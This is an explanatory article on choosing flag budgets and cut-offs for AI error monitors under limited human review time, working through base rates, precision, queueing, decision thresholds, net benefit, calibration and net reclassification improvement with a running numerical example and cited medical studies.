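# Setting flag budgets for AI error monitors when human review is limited

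## Error monitors, flags and the time to review them

An error monitor checks the outputs of another AI system and flags those most likely to be wrong so that a person can review them. The outputs can be anything that can be right or wrong, such as a reading of a brain scan or a statement about what a document contains. Organisations use monitors because people rarely have time to check every output, and doing so would use up much of the time the AI system saved. Without any checks, every mistake would go through. How much a monitor helps therefore depends on how well it separates wrong outputs from correct ones and on how many of the flagged outputs reviewers can get to.

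### From score to flag

The AI system produces an output, and the monitor gives it a score, for instance an estimated chance of error. Somebody has to choose the cut-off score that determines which outputs are flagged. A flag is a request for a person to review one output. The reviewer opens the output and either corrects the mistake or dismisses the flag. Outputs without a flag go through unread.

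*PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that looks for peer-review comments, by human or AI referees, that misstate what a scientific paper contains. A language model first rewrites the comment as one to six plain assertions, without seeing the paper. A much cheaper model then reads the paper and estimates the probability that each assertion is true. The lowest probability becomes the comment's score, so low scores are the suspicious ones. The person checking a flagged comment also sees which assertion failed, and can check that one claim instead of rereading the paper. The monitor in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) instead scores an AI system's reading of a brain scan by counting how many of five extra models agree with it.

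An organisation can fix the cut-off for flagging and let the number of flags vary, or it can flag a fixed number of the most suspicious items. Song and colleagues simulated the second approach by taking the three most suspicious comments on each paper. When their monitor checked all the comments of a review together, those three included an error in 40% of the papers that had one. The figure was 29% when the language model GPT-5.5 read the paper and judged the comments directly.

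### Single outputs and long-run averages

"Monitoring" often refers instead to tracking how well an AI system performs on average. Experts label a sample of past outputs as right or wrong, and the organisation checks whether accuracy has fallen. Most monitoring of radiology AI still takes this form, according to Stanford HAI's policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026). It describes slow, retrospective reviews of small labelled samples. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) put the two activities in separate layers in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects the AI system's report on one patient. In systemic oversight, a designer watches many cases for drift, a change in performance over time, and eventually retrains the system.

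An error monitor indicates which of a system's outputs may be wrong, so that reviewers can decide which to open. They can't decide this from the system's average accuracy alone. If a system is right 95% of the time, reviewers can expect 50 errors in every 1,000 outputs, but they don't know which outputs contain them.

It does not replace the average, though, because reviewers see only the flagged outputs. An organisation can work out from its flags how often a flag is right, but not how many errors the monitor missed. To estimate that, somebody has to check a random sample of the unflagged outputs, which also takes review time. Reliable answers to check against are scarce too. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, lists missing reference data among the main barriers to monitoring, along with the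 difficulty of scaling up human checks as more people use a system.

### Five rates and how they fit together

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs a day and 50 of them are wrong. These numbers are invented but plausible. In the expert-labelled comments that Song and colleagues assembled, 4.8% of those on language-processing papers and 2.5% of those on natural-science papers contained a factual error. Suppose also that a monitor with a strict cut-off flags an average of 22.5 of the 50 wrong outputs and 19 of the 950 correct ones each day. Five rates describe this situation.

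| Rate | Meaning | Strict cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all outputs that are wrong before any review | 50 of 1,000 = 5% |
| Sensitivity | Share of wrong outputs that the monitor flags | 22.5 of 50 = 45% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of correct outputs that the monitor flags | 19 of 950 = 2% |
| Flag rate | Share of all outputs that the monitor flags | 41.5 of 1,000 = 4.15% |
| Precision | Share of flags that point to a real error | 22.5 of 41.5 = 54% |

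The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the monitor flags, not the share of flags that are false. With the strict cut-off, the monitor flags only 2% of correct outputs, yet 46% of its flags are false.

Every flag falls either on a wrong output or on a correct one, which gives an identity:

flag rate = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate

At the strict cut-off, the monitor flags 0.05 × 0.45 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.0415 of all items. Precision is the first term divided by this total, 0.0225 / 0.0415, or about 0.54.

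Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so a one-percentage-point increase in the false-alarm rate adds 9.5 flags a day, while the same increase in sensitivity adds only 0.5.

Precision also changes with the base rate, even if the monitor stays the same. If only 20 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, the strict cut-off would yield 9 true flags and 19.6 false ones, and precision would drop from 54% to 31%. A monitor's precision in one hospital or office may therefore not carry over to the next. In *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015) discussed scores that warn of a patient's decline, an event with a base rate of 0.02 per patient-day. They argued that at such a low rate the usual summary of accuracy, the area under the curve, can mislead. That area is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets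 a higher suspicion score from the monitor than a randomly chosen correct output, so it doesn't reflect the base rate or the number of flags.

Monitors with a similar area under the curve can perform differently at a low flag rate. Among the 5% of comments that the peer-review monitor ranked as most suspicious, errors were two to three times as common as in a random pick. GPT-5.5, judging comments directly, had a similar area under the curve but did little better than random at that flag rate. At a base rate of 4.8%, two to three times the base rate is a precision of about 10% to 14%, and by the identity such a monitor catches only 10% to 15% of all errors when it flags 5% of comments. The strict cut-off in the example has a precision nearly eleven times the base rate, so the example assumes a far better monitor than this real one and is best read as an illustration of the arithmetic.

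### What the reviewers have time for

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the limit on human review as a product: the number of outputs that need review, times the reviewer time that each one takes, must not exceed the reviewer time available. Naito presents this as an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions, but as accounting it is hard to dispute. With an error monitor in place, only the flagged outputs need review, so the limit becomes:

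outputs × flag rate × minutes per review ≤ minutes available

In the running example, each review takes 5 minutes and the reviewers have 4 hours a day between them. They can review 240 / 5 = 48 flags a day, or 4.8% of the 1,000 daily outputs. This is the flag budget, the largest number of outputs that the monitor may flag in a day. Reviewing every output would take more than 83 hours. Even a perfect monitor, which flags every error and nothing else, would exceed the budget by 2 flags, because the outputs contain 50 errors.

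Research in a related field gives the 5-minute figure some support. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates an AI tool that flags possible mistakes in US food-benefit cases, and assumes that each flag takes 5 minutes to review. Caseworkers and applicants, rather than an AI system, make most of those mistakes, but the reviewer's job is much the same. The paper cites a case study in which experienced caseworkers in one state needed under 5 minutes to check a case for income errors alone and about 7.5 minutes for a broader check. At 7.5 minutes per review, the budget in the example shrinks from 48 flags to 32, and the strict cut-off no longer fits within it.

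With a looser cut-off, the same monitor finds more errors but also raises more false flags. The table compares three settings on an average day.

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | All flags | Precision | Review time needed | Within 4 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 45% | 2% | 22.5 | 19 | 41.5 | 54% | 3 h 28 min | Yes |
| Middle | 60% | 5% | 30 | 47.5 | 77.5 | 39% | 6 h 28 min | No |
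| Loose | 80% | 15% | 40 | 142.5 | 182.5 | 22% | 15 h 13 min | No |

Only the strict setting produces few enough flags for the reviewers to open them all, and 22.5 of those flags are real errors. The middle setting flags 30 real errors, but it produces 77.5 flags in total. If the reviewers open 48 of them in no particular order, they reach only 18.6 real errors on average. With the loose setting they reach 10.5. Sorting the flags by score would avoid this loss, though working down a sorted list until time runs out has the same effect as raising the cut-off.

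Reviewers could instead work faster, but to review every flag they would have to spend only about 3 minutes on each at the middle setting and about 80 seconds at the loose setting. Naito cites evidence from patent offices that when promotions cut the hours examiners had for each application, the examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were on average less likely to be valid.

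### Why the budget is a ceiling

A setting that fits reviewers' time on average can still produce too many flags on some days. If each output had the same independent chance of a flag, the strict cut-off would produce more than 48 flags on about 13% of days. Real workloads can vary much more than that. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) reports a simulation of fraud checks in which the review load on one data set averaged 46% of incoming events, below an illustrative limit of 50%, but exceeded that limit in 40.8% of the observed periods.

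Flags left unreviewed at the end of one day join the next day's queue. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model human review of AI outputs as a queue and show that waiting times grow without bound unless average demand stays strictly below capacity. Their formula also shows that delay rises sharply as demand approaches capacity. Suppose that flags arrive at random during working hours, each takes exactly 5 minutes to review, and only one is reviewed at a time. At 41.5 flags a day, a flag waits an average of 16 minutes of working time before review. At 47 a day, the average wait is almost two hours. Where a wrong output does harm quickly, a correct flag may be worth little if it is read too late. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) makes the same point about sudden surges of accurate flags.

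### Two questions for anyone who runs a monitor

The capacity limit rules out cut-offs that produce more flags than the reviewers can check, but that alone is no reason to use all 48 reviews. The strict setting misses 27.5 errors a day. Whether to hire more reviewers to catch some of them depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with the cost of a review. A measure called net benefit quantifies this trade-off. False flags take up review time, and too many of them may also lead reviewers to dismiss true ones.

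Whether the monitor is worth having at all depends on the alternative. Reviewers who spent their 4 hours on 48 outputs picked at random would find 2.4 errors a day on average, against as many as 22.5 with the strict cut-off. But random picking is a weak comparison, because longer comments in the peer-review data were more often wrong, so a reviewer could have done better than chance by reading the long ones. Song and colleagues found that adding their monitor's score to comment length raised the area under the curve by 3.3 points on a scale of 100. Chohlas-Wood used a tougher comparison, a statistical model that already ranks benefit cases by risk. In that simulation, review guided by the risk model alone cost about seven times as much as review that combined it with AI flags. The advantage held over a wide range of assumptions, but the quality of the flags was one of those assumptions. The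 main scenario assumes that the AI tool flags 80% of the errors visible in the case file and that 80% of its flags are right.

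## Decision theory: when a flag is worth a review

A looser cut-off catches more errors but also produces more false flags. Decision theory provides a rule for when this trade-off is worthwhile.

### The threshold probability

Let G stand for the gain from reviewing a wrong output and C for the cost of reviewing a correct one. If an output has a probability p of being wrong, reviewing it brings an expected gain of p × G and an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. The two balance at a single value of p, the threshold probability t:

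t / (1 − t) = C / G, which gives t = C / (C + G)

The left-hand side is the threshold t expressed as odds, so these odds equal the cost divided by the gain. An output is worth reviewing if its chance of error is above t.

In the running example, a review takes 5 minutes. If an uncaught error takes 50 minutes to repair later, opening a wrong output saves a net 45 minutes, while opening a correct one wastes 5. A review is therefore worthwhile when the chance that the output is wrong is above 5 / (5 + 45), or 10%. Reviewers should be willing to open up to ten outputs, on average, for each error they find. The 50 minutes is invented, like the other figures in the example, and the same calculation works with money or injuries in place of minutes.

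The reasoning comes from medicine, where doctors must decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the version developed by the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. The patient may or may not have the disease and may or may not be treated, so there are four possible outcomes, each with its own value. The benefit B is the difference treatment makes to a patient who has the disease, and the harm H is the difference it makes to one who doesn't. Treating and not treating have equal expected value when the probability of disease is 1 / (1 + B/H), which is the formula above in different notation.

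Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) adds the option of a diagnostic test, and this produces two thresholds for the probability of disease. Doctors should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only in between. Similarly, if an AI output is almost certainly wrong, redoing the work may be cheaper than paying someone to confirm the mistake.

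*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) calculates a threshold for ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It gives a missed cancer a harm score of 95, meaning that 95% of such patients die or suffer severe complications, and a detected cancer a score of 15. An unnecessary operation scores 5, and correctly leaving a patient alone scores 0. Detecting a cancer therefore reduces harm by 95 − 15 = 80, and the threshold for operating is 5 / (5 + 80), or about a 6% chance of malignancy.

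### Net benefit

A threshold is enough to decide what to do with one output whose chance of error is known. To compare whole monitors, or several settings of one monitor, an organisation needs a total across many outputs. Vickers and Elkin gave a way to calculate one in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). Their starting point was that the risk at which a patient would accept treatment shows how that patient weighs a false alarm against a miss. They applied the method to models that predict whether prostate cancer has spread to the seminal vesicles, two glands next to the prostate. The surgeon has to decide before the operation whether to remove these glands. Leaving them in risks a return of the cancer, while sparing their tips helps to prevent long-term incontinence (*Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve*, 2016).

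For an error monitor, the event to predict is that the AI system's output is wrong. The formula becomes:

net benefit = base rate × sensitivity − (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate × t / (1 − t)

The first term is the number of true flags per output. The second is the number of false flags per output, multiplied by the odds of the threshold. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, compare these odds to a currency exchange rate because they convert false positives into the same unit as true ones. At a 10% threshold the odds are 1/9, so nine false flags cancel out one true flag. The strict setting therefore has a net benefit of 0.0225 − 0.019 / 9 = 0.0204.

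| Policy | True flags per output | False flags per output | Net benefit at a 10% threshold | Net time saved per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.0225 | 0.0190 | 0.0204 | 15.3 hours |
| Middle | 0.0300 | 0.0475 | 0.0247 | 18.5 hours |
| Loose | 0.0400 | 0.1425 | 0.0242 | 18.1 hours |
| Review everything | 0.0500 | 0.9500 | −0.056 | −41.7 hours |
| Review nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Net benefit is measured in true flags per output. A value of 0.0204 is equivalent to finding 20.4 errors in every 1,000 outputs with no false flags. The highest possible value is the base rate, here 0.05, which only a perfect monitor would reach. The last column converts these values into time, at 45 minutes per true flag.

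An organisation can review everything or nothing without a monitor, so the comparison should include both policies. In this example, reviewing everything finds all 50 errors, but it is the worst policy because it takes more than 83 hours of review to prevent less than 42 hours of repair work.

The middle setting comes out best. Moving to it from the strict setting takes 3 more hours of review a day and prevents 6 hours and 15 minutes of repairs, so hiring more reviewers would be worthwhile if the 50-minute figure is about right. But 4 hours of review a day is not enough to reach 0.0247.

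### How to read a decision curve

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability, with one line for each policy. The table below gives points on these lines for the running example, as net benefit per 1,000 outputs.

| Threshold | Strict | Middle | Loose | Review everything | Review nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22.3 | 29.5 | 38.6 | **40.4** | 0 |
| 5% | 21.5 | 27.5 | **32.5** | 0 | 0 |
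| 10% | 20.4 | **24.7** | 24.2 | −55.6 | 0 |
| 20% | 17.8 | **18.1** | 4.4 | −187.5 | 0 |
| 30% | **14.4** | 9.6 | −21.1 | −357.1 | 0 |

Thresholds on the plot run from low on the left, for people who worry most about missed errors, to high on the right, for people who worry most about wasted reviews. At any threshold, the policy with the highest line is best. The line for reviewing nothing is flat at zero. The line for reviewing everything falls steeply and crosses zero where the threshold equals the base rate, 5% in the example, because at that point the average output is just worth reviewing.

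The stronger baseline for a monitor is reviewing everything when the threshold is below the base rate, and reviewing nothing when it is above. Published comparisons don't always lead with the stronger baseline. *Cite What You Explore* (2026) applies net benefit to language-model predictions of eight diseases, where a positive prediction means referral for follow-up review. All three models tested had a higher net benefit than reviewing every patient at thresholds below, near and above the average prevalence. The results below prevalence are more informative because, above it, reviewing everyone does more harm than good, so a model could beat that policy and still be worse than reviewing no one.

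The three settings in the table keep their cut-offs fixed while the threshold changes. If a monitor outputs trustworthy probabilities, an organisation can do better by setting the cut-off equal to its threshold. With a 10% threshold, it would flag every output with at least a 10% chance of error. Standard decision curves for prediction models set the cut-off this way.

### Marginal precision

The choice between two settings depends only on the flags that the looser one adds. Loosening the cut-off raises net benefit when the number of extra true flags exceeds the number of extra false flags multiplied by t / (1 − t). This is equivalent to requiring that the marginal precision, which is the share of real errors among the extra flags, be greater than t.

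| Change | Extra true flags | Extra false flags | Marginal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to strict | 22.5 | 19 | 54% |
| Strict to middle | 7.5 | 28.5 | 21% |
| Middle to loose | 10 | 95 | 9.5% |
| Loose to everything | 10 | 807.5 | 1.2% |

At a 10% threshold, it is worth loosening the monitor from the strict setting to the middle one, but no further. The last column also gives the thresholds at which the best policy changes. Reviewing everything is best below 1.2%, the loose setting up to 9.5%, the middle setting up to 21% and the strict setting up to 54%. Above 54%, it is best to switch the monitor off.

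The loose setting adds 105 daily flags to the middle setting's 77.5 fairly good ones, and only 9.5% of the added flags point to a real error, just below the 10% threshold. This isn't visible in the loose setting's overall precision, which is 22% across all 182.5 flags, so a manager who checked only that figure would approve the setting. Overall precision shows whether the flags as a group are better than no flags, but not whether the last ones were worth adding. The loss here is small, about 25 minutes a day, because 9.5% is so close to the threshold.

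A biopsy example in Vickers and colleagues' 2016 paper illustrates the same point. Of 100 men with a raised blood marker for prostate cancer, 25 have a high-grade tumour. If doctors used a new test to decide whom to biopsy, they would biopsy 72 of the men and find 22 of the tumours, sparing 28 men the procedure but missing three tumours. At a 10% threshold, the test has a net benefit of 16.4 per 100 men, against 16.7 for a biopsy of everyone. Biopsying everyone has the higher net benefit because three of the 28 spared men, or 10.7%, have a high-grade tumour, which is just above the threshold. The test would be the better choice for a doctor with a threshold of 15%.

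Marginal precision can also be calculated from patient results. *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram*, a 2026 prostate-cancer study, compares several biopsy thresholds with a fixed rule already in use. A 30% threshold avoided 65 biopsies but missed six more clinically significant cancers than the fixed rule. A 25% threshold avoided 44 biopsies and missed no more cancers than the rule. Lowering the threshold from 30% to 25% added 21 biopsies and found six more cancers, a marginal precision of about 29%.

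An organisation can estimate its own monitor's marginal precision by having reviewers check a sample of outputs that score just below the current cut-off, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If 10 out of 100 such outputs are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 5% to 18%, which is too wide to show whether it is above or below a 10% threshold.

### Asking reviewers for a threshold

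Few people can name their threshold probability directly, but many can say how much fruitless work they would accept. Vickers and colleagues recommend asking how many biopsies a doctor would carry out to find one aggressive cancer. An answer of ten means a threshold of 10%. For a monitor, reviewers can be asked how many flags they would open to find one error. The question should be about doubtful flags that all have about the same chance of being right, because a reviewer who thinks of the whole queue may give an average that includes the easy ones.

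A range of thresholds is easier to defend than a single number. The urologist quoted in the 2016 paper gave a personal threshold for biopsy of about a 10% risk of cancer and guessed that some colleagues would go as low as 6% or 7%. The urologist ruled out anything under 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies lead to an infection and the risk of cancer should be higher than that. At the other end, few patients with a risk above 20% would refuse a biopsy. Ranges can be wide even among specialists. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) report a range of 5% to 40% for the ADNEX model, based on discussions with clinicians in different countries.

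Reviewers know how much work a false flag creates for them, but they may know less about the harm an error does after it leaves the office, so the people who bear that harm should also help choose the threshold for flagging. For medical models, *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* recommends choosing the threshold, or a range of thresholds, after discussion with clinical experts and patient focus groups.

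Under the same guidance, researchers should choose the threshold before they analyse a model's usefulness. In the decision-curve table, each of the three settings is the best policy at some threshold, so someone who wanted to justify the loose setting could propose 5% after seeing the results, and someone who wanted fewer flags could propose 30%. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe a more innocent version of this mistake, in which researchers notice that their model does best between 30% and 40% and conclude that patients should accept treatment at that level of risk. The threshold should come from the harms and benefits, and the curve then shows whether the model helps people who use that threshold.

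Letting software pick the cut-off that looks best in the data has a similar flaw, because every such rule makes a hidden assumption about how harmful each kind of error is. With ADNEX, Wynants and colleagues found that a cut-off of 31% misclassified the fewest patients, compared with the 6% they had derived from the harms. Minimizing misclassifications treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally bad. Raising the cut-off from 6% to 31% lowers the share of cancers detected from 98% to 88%. A different sample of patients could also have produced a different cut-off.

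Many monitors are language models. It is safer to have such a monitor estimate the chance of error and to apply the threshold outside the model, where people can inspect and change it, than to state in the prompt how bad each kind of error is and let the model decide what to flag. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four models to classify diabetes risk as high or low for 768 patient records. They told the models how bad a miss was relative to a false alarm, using 11 ratios and three phrasings. In only two of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing did the model respond correctly both when misses became worse and when false alarms did. Yet the models' internal activity separated patients with and without diabetes about as well as conventional classifiers do. The four models, from the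 Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, are old by now, and newer ones may do better.

### Objections to net benefit

The threshold is subjective, as critics complain, and *Decision curve analysis revisited* notes that it varies from clinician to clinician and from patient to patient. But an organisation that doesn't name a threshold still implies one by the setting it chooses. If it has the capacity for more reviews but keeps the strict setting, it is acting as if its threshold were at least 21%, which means that it values catching an error at less than four false flags. Some conclusions don't need an exact threshold. Between 5% and 20%, all three settings in the example beat both reviewing everything and reviewing nothing, so people who disagree within that range can still agree to use the monitor. They would not agree on the setting, because the loose one is best below 9.5% and the middle one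 is best above it.

A monitor's scores may also be poorly calibrated. Scores are calibrated if they match actual error rates, so that about 10% of outputs with a stated 10% chance of error are wrong. Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, simulated large sets of cases with known risks and then distorted the predictions. The distortions lowered net benefit, and some made a model worse than having no model. This happened when a model understated risk at thresholds below the base rate or overstated it at thresholds above the base rate. In the running example, the 10% threshold is above the 5% base rate, so the risk comes from overstatement. A monitor that overstates the chance of error would flag too many correct outputs, and in a bad case the organisation would do better to review nothing.

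A model can rank cases well and still have this problem, because multiplying every score by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged. Recalibrating the scores often fixes it. In an example from Van Calster and Vickers, a testicular-cancer model had a respectable area under the curve of 0.77 at a new hospital but did worse than treating everyone at thresholds up to 15%. After they corrected its predictions to match the outcomes there, it no longer did worse than either default. The language models in *Cite What You Explore* also needed recalibration. Their raw probabilities had a higher average squared error than giving every patient the average risk, and a correction fitted on separate data improved them. A team with enough labelled outputs can also set the cut-off by the marginal precision it measures, without treating the scores as probabilities.

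Net benefit also counts every true flag equally, whether the reviewer finds a misspelt name or a missed haemorrhage. Where people can tell in advance which outputs matter most, they can use several thresholds. With 5-minute reviews, an output whose errors take 20 minutes to repair has a threshold of 25%, and one whose errors do the equivalent of 500 minutes of harm has a threshold of 1%. When severity becomes clear only after the review, the gain G has to be an average over the errors the monitor finds, which may be the less serious ones. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that the threshold model assumes the value of each outcome is independent of its probability. A monitor would break this assumption if the errors it gave the highest probabilities were glaring ones that users would have noticed anyway.

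False flags can do more harm than the time spent reviewing them suggests. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a 2026 study of neurocritical care patients, tests predictions of death in hospital. The decision curve looked favourable, but almost 70% of the patients the model classed as high-risk at another site survived to discharge. A false prediction of death could lead staff to give up on a patient too early, a harm the analysis did not include. A higher threshold can account for that harm if someone can estimate its size. Other concerns can't be built into a threshold. *From Incremental Validity to Decision Utility* (Pedraja-Rejas, Araneda-Guirriman and Rodríguez-Ponce, 2026), a proposal for judging intelligence tests in schools, uses net benefit to account for base rates and the consequences of errors, but calls for separate checks on fairness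 between groups and on public legitimacy.

The hardest objection to answer is that each false flag may do more harm as the number of flags rises. The formula gives the hundredth false flag of the day the same weight as the first. Yet reviewers may start to dismiss true flags when most of what they see is false, and Wynants and colleagues observe that where waiting lists are long, false positives also delay care for patients who need it. In the example, the strict setting would be better than the middle one if each of the middle setting's 28.5 additional false flags did more than about 2.4 times the usual harm. It would also be better if the extra flags increased the harm from all 47.5 false flags by more than about 80%. Both increases are plausible, so net benefit calculated with a constant weight is best treated as the optimistic case for loosening a cut-off.

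The monitor has running costs too. Vickers and colleagues' 2019 guide subtracts a fixed amount from net benefit for the burden of a test. If scoring 1,000 outputs cost as much as an hour of reviewer time, each setting in the example would lose 60 / 45, or about 1.3, from its net benefit per 1,000 outputs. This wouldn't change the order of the settings, but it could erase the advantage of a monitor that is only slightly better than reviewing nothing.

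### Current guidance on performance measures

The final version of Van Calster and colleagues' overview, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025), assesses 32 measures on two criteria. A measure should be proper, meaning that the correct probabilities score at least as well on average as any wrong ones. It should also either describe statistical performance or weigh the consequences of decisions with explicit costs, without mixing the two. Seventeen measures met both criteria, 14 met one, and only the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity into a single number, met neither.

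The running example shows what can go wrong with accuracy and the Youden index, the measures the overview warns against. Accuracy is the share of outputs the monitor classifies correctly, and the Youden index is sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate.

| Measure | Strict | Middle | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | **95.4%** | 93.3% | 84.8% |
| F1 score | **0.49** | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Youden index | 0.43 | 0.55 | **0.65** |
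| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | 0.0204 | **0.0247** | 0.0242 |

None of the three popular measures selects the best setting for the organisation. Accuracy gives missed errors and false flags equal weight, so maximising it means flagging only when the probability of error exceeds 50%. A monitor that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 95.0%. Maximising the Youden index means flagging whenever the probability of error exceeds the base rate, which is a low threshold when errors are rare.

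In their overview, Van Calster and colleagues recommend that researchers always report four things: the area under the curve, a calibration plot, a measure of usefulness such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for cases with and without the event. They disagree with Romero-Brufau and colleagues, who argued that the area under the curve can mislead when events are rare. In the 2024 version, they reply that it correctly measures how well a model ranks cases and was never meant to reflect how much each kind of error matters. They add that even a very high value doesn't show that a model is useful, so the two positions lead to much the same advice for choosing a cut-off. They also reject net reclassification improvement, a popular way to compare two models, as invalid.

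Reliable figures also require enough errors in the labelled sample. Early recommendations cited in the overview call for at least 100 to 200 events (here, errors), which means labelling 2,000 to 4,000 outputs at a 5% base rate. Researchers disagree about whether net benefit needs confidence intervals. The 2019 guide argues that a decision-maker should choose the option with the highest expected value even if the difference is not statistically significant, and that intervals mainly help to decide whether to collect more data. The middle and loose settings are nearly tied, so labelling more data to separate them may not be worth the effort.

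Published studies often fall short of this guidance. In *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues (2026) reviewed machine-learning models for heart surgery and found that most studies focus on how well a model ranks patients and seldom report calibration or net benefit. In one of the better studies they discuss, which covered more than 220,000 adults, the area under the curve rose from about 0.82 with an established risk score to about 0.83 with machine learning, and calibration did not improve. The decision curves favoured the new models, but the investigators judged the clinical impact modest.

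## Net reclassification improvement and why it can mislead

The area under the curve typically rises only slightly, as it did in the heart-surgery study, when researchers add information to a prediction model that already works fairly well. Statisticians proposed net reclassification improvement (NRI) because they suspected that such small rises hide real progress. Current guidance rejects NRI, but medical researchers still report it, and a buyer may see it in the evidence for an error monitor.

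### Why statisticians wanted a new measure

*Evaluating the added predictive ability of a new marker* (Pencina, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2007) introduced net reclassification improvement (NRI) to assess whether a new marker, such as a blood test, improves a model that predicts a disease. Promising markers for heart disease had repeatedly done little to raise the area under the curve. In one study the paper cites, adding two new risk factors to a model for women raised the area from 0.805 to 0.808, yet about 30% of the women changed risk category.

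Counting the changes is not enough, because some are for the worse. Suppose a new model moves 100 people from the 10–20% risk category to the one above 20%, and 25 of them later fall ill. The group's actual risk fits its new category, but only those 25 people are better placed than before. The other 75 should have stayed where they were. Pencina and colleagues therefore treated people who develop the disease (events) separately from people who do not (non-events):

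NRI = (share of events moving up − share of events moving down) + (share of non-events moving down − share of non-events moving up)

The first bracket is the event part and the second is the non-event part.

Pencina and colleagues illustrated the NRI by adding HDL cholesterol to a model of coronary heart disease, using data from 3,264 participants in the Framingham Heart Study. Over ten years, 183 of them had a first coronary event. With categories divided at 6% and 20% risk, adding HDL moved 29 of the 183 to a higher category and 7 to a lower one, for an event part of +0.120. Among the other 3,081 people, 174 moved down and 173 moved up, so the non-event part was practically zero. The total NRI of 0.121 was highly significant, but the rise in the area under the curve, from 0.762 to 0.774, was not significant. Pencina and colleagues warned that the NRI result depended on a somewhat arbitrary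 choice of categories, and they still wanted the area under the curve to be the first criterion.

This original form is the category-based NRI. A later version, the category-free NRI, counts any rise in predicted risk as a move up and any fall as a move down, however small. The weighted NRI, which is for two categories, multiplies the net number of events moved up by the saving from catching one event, and the net number of non-events moved down by the saving from leaving one non-event alone. It then adds the two products and divides by the number of people.

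The unweighted versions of NRI can range from −2 to +2, so they are not percentages. *Net Reclassification Indices for Evaluating Risk Prediction Instruments* (Kerr, Wang and colleagues, 2013) says it is a common mistake to read NRI as the proportion of patients who moved to a more appropriate category.

### Two ways to apply NRI to a monitor

NRI can describe how a monitor sorts outputs, with "accept" and "review" as the categories and an error by the AI system as the event. Moving a wrong output from "accept" to "review" raises the NRI, and moving a correct output the same way lowers it. In the running example, switching on the monitor at its strict setting sends 45% of wrong outputs and 2% of correct ones to review, so the NRI is 0.45 − 0.02 = +0.43.

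NRI can also measure how review changes the final diagnoses. Suppose the 1,000 daily outputs are readings of brain scans, and 100 of the scans show a haemorrhage. The event is now a haemorrhage, and NRI compares the AI system's reading with the reading after review. Suppose also that the system's 50 errors are 20 missed haemorrhages and 30 false findings, and that the strict setting flags 45% of each kind. If the reviewers correct every flagged error, 9 of the 100 haemorrhages and 13.5 of the 900 clear scans move to the right diagnosis, and the NRI is 0.09 + 0.015 = +0.105. If they correct only two-thirds of those errors, the NRI drops to +0.07, even though the monitor is the same. It drops further if they wrongly change some of the 19 correct readings that the monitor also flagged.

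A diagnosis-based NRI also leaves out the time spent on review. A false flag that the reviewer rightly dismisses doesn't change the diagnosis, so it doesn't affect the NRI. With perfect reviewers, the loose setting would score +0.187, and reviewing everything would score +0.233, the highest possible value, no matter how long the review took. A diagnosis-based NRI can show that a team gets more diagnoses right with a monitor than without one, but it can't show how many flags to allow. The calculations below therefore use the categories "accept" and "review".

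### The link to net benefit

With only two categories, an output can move up only by going from "accept" to "review". The net share of wrong outputs that do so is the change in sensitivity, and the net share of correct outputs that do so is the change in the false-alarm rate. Therefore:

NRI = change in sensitivity − change in false-alarm rate

This is also the change in the Youden index. Now write b for the base rate, t for the threshold probability, ΔS for the change in sensitivity and ΔF for the change in the false-alarm rate. The change in net benefit is:

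ΔNB = b × ΔS − (1 − b) × ΔF × t / (1 − t)

Suppose the threshold equals the base rate, so that t = b. The factor (1 − b) × b / (1 − b) reduces to b, which leaves:

ΔNB = b × ΔS − b × ΔF = b × NRI

Dividing both sides by b gives NRI = ΔNB / b. So the two-category NRI is the change in net benefit, divided by the base rate, for an organisation whose threshold happens to equal its base rate.

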